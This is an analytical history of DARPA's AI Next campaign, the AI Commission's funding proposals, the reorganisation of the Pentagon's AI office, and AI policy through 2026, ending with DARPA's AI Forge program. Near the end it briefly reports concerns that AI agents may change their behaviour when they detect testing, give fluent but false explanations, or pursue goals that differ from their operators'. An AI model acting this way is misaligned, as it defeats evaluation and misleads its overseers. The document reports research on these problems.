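The Commission published its strategy, *The Final Report*, in March 2021. It wrote that the government was not prepared to defend the country "in the coming AI era" and that the Defense Department should have the foundations for widespread use of AI in place by 2025. The Washington Times (2021) quoted a passage that called China "an AI peer" in at least some areas, but the chapter *Accelerating AI Innovation* begins by stating that the United States was still the world's leader. The two statements are compatible if the United States led overall and China equaled it in particular fields.

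The commissioners warned in the *Final Report Executive Summary* that the armed forces could lose their technical advantage within a decade if they did not adopt AI faster. DARPA's argument had been about research. Even if DARPA was right about the third wave, the military could still fall behind by failing to use the AI it already had.

The Commission admired how DARPA worked. It wanted Congress to create a National Technology Foundation, which would turn scientific ideas into working technology and have a budget of $20 billion a year by 2026. One part of it would use independent program managers, as DARPA did. According to *Accelerating AI Innovation*, DARPA already did this kind of work effectively, but only for national security and mostly through set programs. The Commission did not want the new foundation to take money from DARPA.

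Much of AI Next's agenda also appears in the chapter's list of research that companies might neglect. The list includes defenses against attack, better ways of testing AI, commonsense knowledge and systems that can explain causes. The Commission wanted civilian agencies to fund this research too, which suggests that it accepted DARPA's view of what companies would neglect. It also described common sense as a persistent problem, two and a half years after DARPA launched Machine Common Sense.

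The final report seemed to promise DARPA a great deal of money. Federal Budget IQ's *AI Commission Makes Bold Funding Recommendations* (2021), an analysis by a budget research service, added up the requests for DARPA and got $500 million for 2022 and $4.6 billion for later years. Most of this was for chips, as the details in NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* show:

| Purpose | 2022 | 2022 to 2026 |
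|---|---|---|
| Electronics Resurgence Initiative | $400 million | $5 billion |
| Detecting and countering disinformation | $60–80 million | $300–400 million |
| AI for cyber defense | $20 million | $100 million |

The five-year totals in the last two rows assume that Congress would provide the same amount every year, as the Commission intended. Federal Budget IQ excluded the later years of those two requests, so its entire $4.6 billion total was for chips.

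The Commission requested this money in its chapter on microelectronics, so it would be misleading to call it an expansion of AI Next. Chips and AI do overlap, since AI needs fast processors and Highnam had listed the Electronics Resurgence Initiative among the DARPA projects that used AI. The other two requests totaled $80 million to $100 million a year, about a fifth of DARPA's AI request for 2021. The Commission also asked for $8 billion for AI research across the Defense Department, but the table does not give DARPA's share.

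### The $32 billion target

The Commission's boldest request was for research outside defense. It asked Congress to provide $2 billion in 2022 and double that every year, reaching $32 billion in 2026, for a five-year total of $62 billion.

The government spent about $1 billion on such research in 2020, and the Trump administration proposed $1.5 billion for 2021. The plan was already behind schedule when the Commission published it, because a year earlier the commissioners had wanted $2 billion for 2021. The proposed 50 percent increase was large for federal research, but continued growth at that rate would have brought spending to only about $11 billion in 2026, roughly a third of the target.

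Finding enough researchers would also have been difficult. The Commission had warned that professors were leaving for industry, citing a count of 40 AI faculty members who left North American universities for companies in 2018. It wanted to use some of the new money for fellowships and faculty awards, which would help, but training a professor takes much longer than a year. The Commission recommended that budgets for its chip programs grow as researchers became able to use the money, but it attached no such condition to the yearly doubling for AI.

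Two House subcommittees questioned Schmidt, Work and two other commissioners on 12 March 2021, and much of the discussion was about the shortage of technical staff in government. According to Federal Budget IQ, nobody asked directly about the overall funding recommendations, which came to more than $170 billion over several years. The service thought lawmakers took many of the findings seriously, but it advised readers to treat the sums as "aspirational" because Congress had limited room in the budget.

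## What became of the campaign and the policy around it, 2021 to 2026

### The end of AI Next

DARPA lists AI Next as complete but gives no end date. The campaign was still running in April 2022, when the agency's director, Stefanie Tompkins, described it to a Senate subcommittee in the present tense. In 2023 DARPA began AI Forward, an initiative on trustworthy AI for the military. DARPA wrote on the initiative's page, *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*, that it had invested more than $2 billion through AI Next since 2018. The campaign therefore probably ended in 2023, after the five years Walker had planned.

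The spending also matches the plan. In March 2021 Highnam put it at about $400 million a year, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The number of programs advancing AI grew from more than 30 in 2021 (Highnam, *Defense Innovation and Research*) to more than 39 in 2022 (Tompkins, *Accelerating Innovation for the Warfighter*).

AI also spread through the rest of the agency. About a third of DARPA's programs used it in 2018 and about half in March 2021. DARPA's *AI Forward Recap Q&A* (2023) gives a figure of roughly 70 percent by October 2023. Little of this growth was due to AI Next. Highnam called it "organic" and said research teams had moved to AI techniques because they worked best.

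### What the research achieved

DARPA's pages about the finished campaign mostly list its original aims. DARPA officials gave Congress more detail, but they chose programs that were going well.

The most impressive result came from Learning with Less Labeling, a program to reduce the number of labeled examples that machine learning needs. Commercial image recognition often fails on military pictures, which may be noisy or come from unusual sensors, and the Pentagon rarely has millions of labeled examples for retraining it. Tompkins reported that researchers had used a thousandth of the labeled data that conventional methods need, with a 10 percent loss of accuracy. DARPA was already sharing the technique with military partners, but its goal was to need only a millionth of the data, a further thousandfold reduction.

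Tompkins's "representative example" of AI Next was SIGMA+, a sensor network for detecting chemical, biological, nuclear and similar attacks on cities. In 2021 researchers put sensors in Indianapolis police cars for three months, recorded the normal chemical and biological background, and used AI to pick out harmless stand-ins for chemical weapons. The system cut nuisance alarms by 75 percent. Tompkins did not say what share of simulated attacks it detected, and making a detector less sensitive can always reduce nuisance alarms.

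A year earlier, Highnam had used Assured Autonomy as the representative example. Researchers tested the program's safety methods on a small aircraft as it taxied. The aircraft steered around an obstacle and stopped when something obscured its camera. AI Next was meant to prevent this kind of failure, though taxiing is much simpler than flying in combat. Highnam called the results "early signs of progress".

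Explainable AI had more ambiguous results. The program ran from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). When researchers in the field compared four ways of explaining a system's decisions to its users, none was clearly best. Matt Turek, who managed the program in its last years, said at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that he thought it had helped to establish a research field but that a lot of work remained (CSIS, *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD*, 2024).

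DARPA had planned to test its Machine Common Sense systems every six months, but neither Highnam nor Tompkins gave Congress any scores for the program in their accounts of AI Next.

AI Exploration grew quickly. By April 2022 DARPA had made 244 awards on more than 37 topics, and Tompkins said the results had led to at least two significant research investments. That is about one for every 18 topics, but a low rate is reasonable for a program that funded cheap tests of risky ideas, and some of the later projects had not finished.

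The campaign's plans for office work seem to have had little effect. DARPA had wanted to accredit a software system in a day, but in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still ordering the Pentagon to eliminate "blockers" in the same approval process.

### Transfers to the military

In 2019 General Shanahan had not yet identified any DARPA programs for the Joint AI Center to take over. DARPA later gave the center algorithms from Media Forensics, a program on detecting manipulated images and video, to assess and demonstrate to the armed forces. The center's successor received tools from Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, which developed defenses against altered inputs, such as a sticker that makes a classifier mistake a tank for a school bus. Researchers at Google helped develop some of those defenses, and DARPA also released tools to the public.

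The Air Force tried another DARPA tool in a large exercise in 2020. When an air commander faced incoming threats, the software analyzed thousands of combinations of sensors and weapons from different services and recommended a response. AI Next's portfolio included this kind of work, which DARPA calls building "kill-chains".

These examples show that DARPA could find military partners. They are weaker evidence that the military came to depend on its tools, because a demonstration can succeed without anyone buying the tool. Media Forensics started in 2016, two years before AI Next. Turek said the most efficient way to get a tool into the Pentagon was sometimes through a company, which could pay for upkeep from its other sales.

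### The third-wave forecast

Most of the progress toward machines that use common sense and reason in context came from much larger second-wave systems, although DARPA had expected it to require a new kind of AI. A large language model learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in enormous amounts of text. Turek explained the "scaling hypothesis" behind such models, that more data and larger models will produce more intelligence. Its supporters argue that a model can only keep improving its predictions by building an internal model of the world. If they are right, statistical learning can produce what Launchbury expected from the third wave.

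In March 2024 Turek doubted that this approach would guarantee human-level intelligence. He also said he had never been so uncertain about which technical approach was right.

Test results on common sense already favored the supporters. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 95.3 percent on HellaSwag, a test in which a system picks the most plausible continuation of a short description. DARPA's final target for the Web-based systems in Machine Common Sense had been 80 percent. A multiple-choice test can't show that a model would act sensibly in an unfamiliar situation, but DARPA had chosen that kind of test for those systems.

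A language model can answer a question correctly once and get it wrong on another try, or when someone rewords it, and a high average score can hide this unreliability. Turek said that language models could help automate office work, but this was a long way from making a life-or-death decision, or even recommending one to a person.

Of the four complaints DARPA made about second-wave AI in 2018, dependence on data still applies to training. Turek pointed out that leading models learn from essentially the whole Internet, which the government's own collections can't match. Once trained, however, a model can often take on a new task from a written instruction or a few examples, so the complaint that these systems don't adapt is now much weaker.

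The complaints about guarantees and explanations have held up better. *AI Forge* (2026), a DARPA report on research priorities, states that existing tests do not credibly predict how AI agents will perform in real use. A capable agent may learn that it is being tested and change its behavior. The report also warns of explanations that are fluent but false. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Turek, said that a language model's explanation of its own answer often bears no resemblance to what actually caused it.

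DARPA specifically expected researchers to go beyond statistical learning, and for common-sense reasoning this forecast was mostly wrong. Today's models could be called third-wave AI, since DARPA defined the third wave by its abilities, but by that standard any method that worked would have confirmed the forecast. DARPA was right that better performance would not by itself make AI dependable enough for a weapon.

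### Who paid for the advances

DARPA's argument about China relied on this forecast. Highnam had expected other countries to crowd into second-wave research while the United States developed the third wave. The main competition remained in second-wave AI, and companies funded most of that work.

The Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, planned in its January 2026 strategy to benefit from "hundreds of billions" of dollars in private American investment (Department of War, 2026). AI Next's $400 million a year was far less. DARPA had already come to rely on private companies' models. For its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to find and fix software flaws automatically, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic gave competitors access to their systems.

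Companies also built China's leading models, which by late 2026 were some months behind the best American ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the models anyone can download, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Bloomberg reported in November that Alibaba claimed its Qwen4-Max could rival Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. China's government supports AI too, but how much it spends is hard to establish.

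In DefenseScoop's *How DARPA's AI Forward program seeks new directions* (2023), Turek credited systems such as ChatGPT partly to DARPA's AI research since the 1960s and partly to industry's investments. This is a reasonable claim about DARPA's long history, but it is weak evidence for the influence of AI Next, since Turek himself dated the takeoff of modern machine learning to about 2012, before the campaign began.

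The United States still led in AI in 2026, so DARPA's hope came true in a narrow sense, but there is little sign that AI Next was the reason. The Department of War listed computing power, new models, entrepreneurs, capital markets and combat data as America's main advantages, and left out the universities and government laboratories that Highnam had emphasized. AI Next may have helped more in specialized military systems, where secrecy makes comparisons with China difficult. Tompkins was cautious about the comparison in 2024, saying "it's never as simple as ahead or behind" (Mitchell, 2024, *DARPA director cites U.S. advantages in AI race with China*).

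### The Chief Digital and AI Office

The Pentagon twice reorganized its work on putting AI into use. In December 2021, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which absorbed the Joint AI Center in June 2022. The new office also handled data and digital services and reported directly to the deputy secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) describes this reporting line as a promotion from the center's original place under the chief information officer.

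On 14 August 2025 Hicks's successor, Steve Feinberg, put the CDAO under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who also oversaw DARPA. This ended the formal division of 2019, under which delivery and research answered to different senior officials. Michael could now settle disagreements between DARPA and the CDAO about handovers himself.

The CDAO (2025) said the move would speed up the adoption of commercial AI. General Shanahan, by then retired, thought it would slow adoption. He told Breaking Defense that taking an office away from the deputy secretary sent the forces a clear message: "This isn't a priority" (*Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it's 'demoting AI'*, 2025). Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon policy official, also called it risky, but said it could succeed if the services had already made enough progress with AI on their own.

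Critics had a precedent in the Defense Innovation Unit, which had also once reported to the research under secretary. Senior officials reportedly felt that this limited its influence. Congress later required the unit's director to report directly to the secretary.

The January 2026 strategy eased some of these worries. The CDAO had to report its progress monthly to Michael and the deputy secretary. It could also order any part of the Department to release data to cleared users with a valid purpose, and anyone who refused had seven days to justify it to Michael. The Joint AI Center never had this power, and bad or inaccessible data had held up its early projects.

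The merger may threaten long-term research more than delivery. In November 2025 Michael cut the Department's list of critical technologies from 14 to six. One was "Applied Artificial Intelligence", and he planned to move all six from prototype to production through "sprints", according to the University of Arizona's *War Department refocuses AI, hypersonics and directed energy major strategy overhaul*. An official who has to show results every month may find it harder to defend a DARPA project that needs 10 years.

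### DARPA and China in the later policies

The CDAO's Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy of November 2023 built on the 2018 strategy. It was about adoption, which was more the CDAO's job than DARPA's.

America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's national AI policy, gave DARPA a clearer assignment in July 2025. It called for a DARPA-led program to understand how AI systems work internally, keep them under control, and make them resistant to attack. Much of this had been on AI Next's agenda.

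Hegseth signed the Department of War's AI strategy on 9 January 2026. It does not mention DARPA, although its orders to all defense agencies apply to DARPA. Each agency had 30 days to choose at least three projects modeled on seven "Pace-Setting Projects", which ranged from drone swarms to AI agents for office work. Hegseth also wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

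President Trump's memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), followed on 5 June. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum, and *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) argues that it put fast adoption ahead of cautious governance. The new memorandum does not mention DARPA either. It required agencies to prioritize research on making AI reliable, robust and controllable, but only "subject to the availability of appropriations", a condition Trump had also attached to his 2019 order.

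The two 2026 documents refer to adversaries and competitors without naming China. Earlier, the 2023 strategy had supported the 2022 National Defense Strategy, which called China the Pentagon's "pacing challenge", and the AI Action Plan had included a section on countering Chinese influence in international organizations. Officials were probably no less worried about China in 2026. Hegseth described military AI as a race, and the White House ordered help for companies against "malicious distillation attacks", in which a rival trains its model on the outputs of another company's model. Both 2026 documents also provide for classified annexes.

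### What happened to the ethical principles

The 2023 strategy's aims included responsible AI, and the AI Action Plan directed the Department to keep refining its guidance on the subject. Hegseth gave the term a different meaning in January 2026. Under the heading "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", he rejected models with "ideological 'tuning'" and told officials to put "any lawful use" clauses into contracts for AI services. He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

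The strategy neither repeals nor mentions the 2020 principles. But Hegseth ordered the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his directives and created a board that could waive requirements not set by law. Esper had adopted the principles as Department policy, which gave them less protection than an act of Congress would have.

NSPM-11 restored much of their content without using their name:

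| 2020 principle | Closest provision in NSPM-11 |
|---|---|
| Responsible | Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for lawful use and civil liberties |
| Equitable | A ban on using AI to "embed ideological bias" |
| Traceable | Training on what AI can and cannot do |
| Reliable | Standard methods for testing and evaluating AI |
| Governable | The ability to monitor a system and correct it |

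The match is weakest for equity. The 2020 principle dealt with unintended bias, which need not be ideological, such as a face recognition system making more mistakes about one group than another. Traceability also lost its explicit requirements for auditable data sources and documentation.

NSPM-11 gave the Department 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons and called for new testing methods within 120 days. Thorough testing may conflict with Hegseth's 30-day target for new models, and he had listed testing as a possible obstacle to speed. Commanders could therefore face pressure to use a model before anyone knew how it might fail.

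### AI Forge

DARPA is carrying out its assignment from the AI Action Plan through a program called AI Forge. DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced the program in June 2026, working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that evaluates AI. University teams lead the research, and companies are to provide computing power and access to their best models. NSF said the program had 15 research challenges, which grew out of discussions with AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies.

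One challenge is to find ways for a model to recognize when a task is beyond its abilities and ask a person for help. Another is to build secure enclosures that prevent an AI agent from leaking secrets or taking forbidden actions, even if the agent's goals differ from its operator's. DARPA also wants methods for tracing a failure back through a long series of actions when nobody can inspect the model's inner workings. It plans to revise the challenges every six months.

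DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, describes grants of $750,000 to $3 million or more for up to a year, with several awards annually. Ten awards of $3 million would cost $30 million, less than a tenth of what AI Next spent in a year. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the program's page, reports nearly 130 responses.

DARPA expected to limit key research roles to American citizens and permanent residents. This would exclude many of the foreign students and scholars that American universities rely on. But the agency preferred to share the results under open-source licenses, which would let people in China use whatever the teams released.

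As with AI Next, DARPA justifies AI Forge by arguing that companies neglect problems with no quick commercial payoff, and its priorities again include explanation and resistance to attack. AI Forge most closely resembles AI Exploration, which also paid for short, risky projects. But AI Next was a broad campaign that included most of DARPA's work on AI, and in it the agency envisioned a new kind of machine. The teams in AI Forge will start with large models that companies have already built and try to make them safe enough for the military to use.
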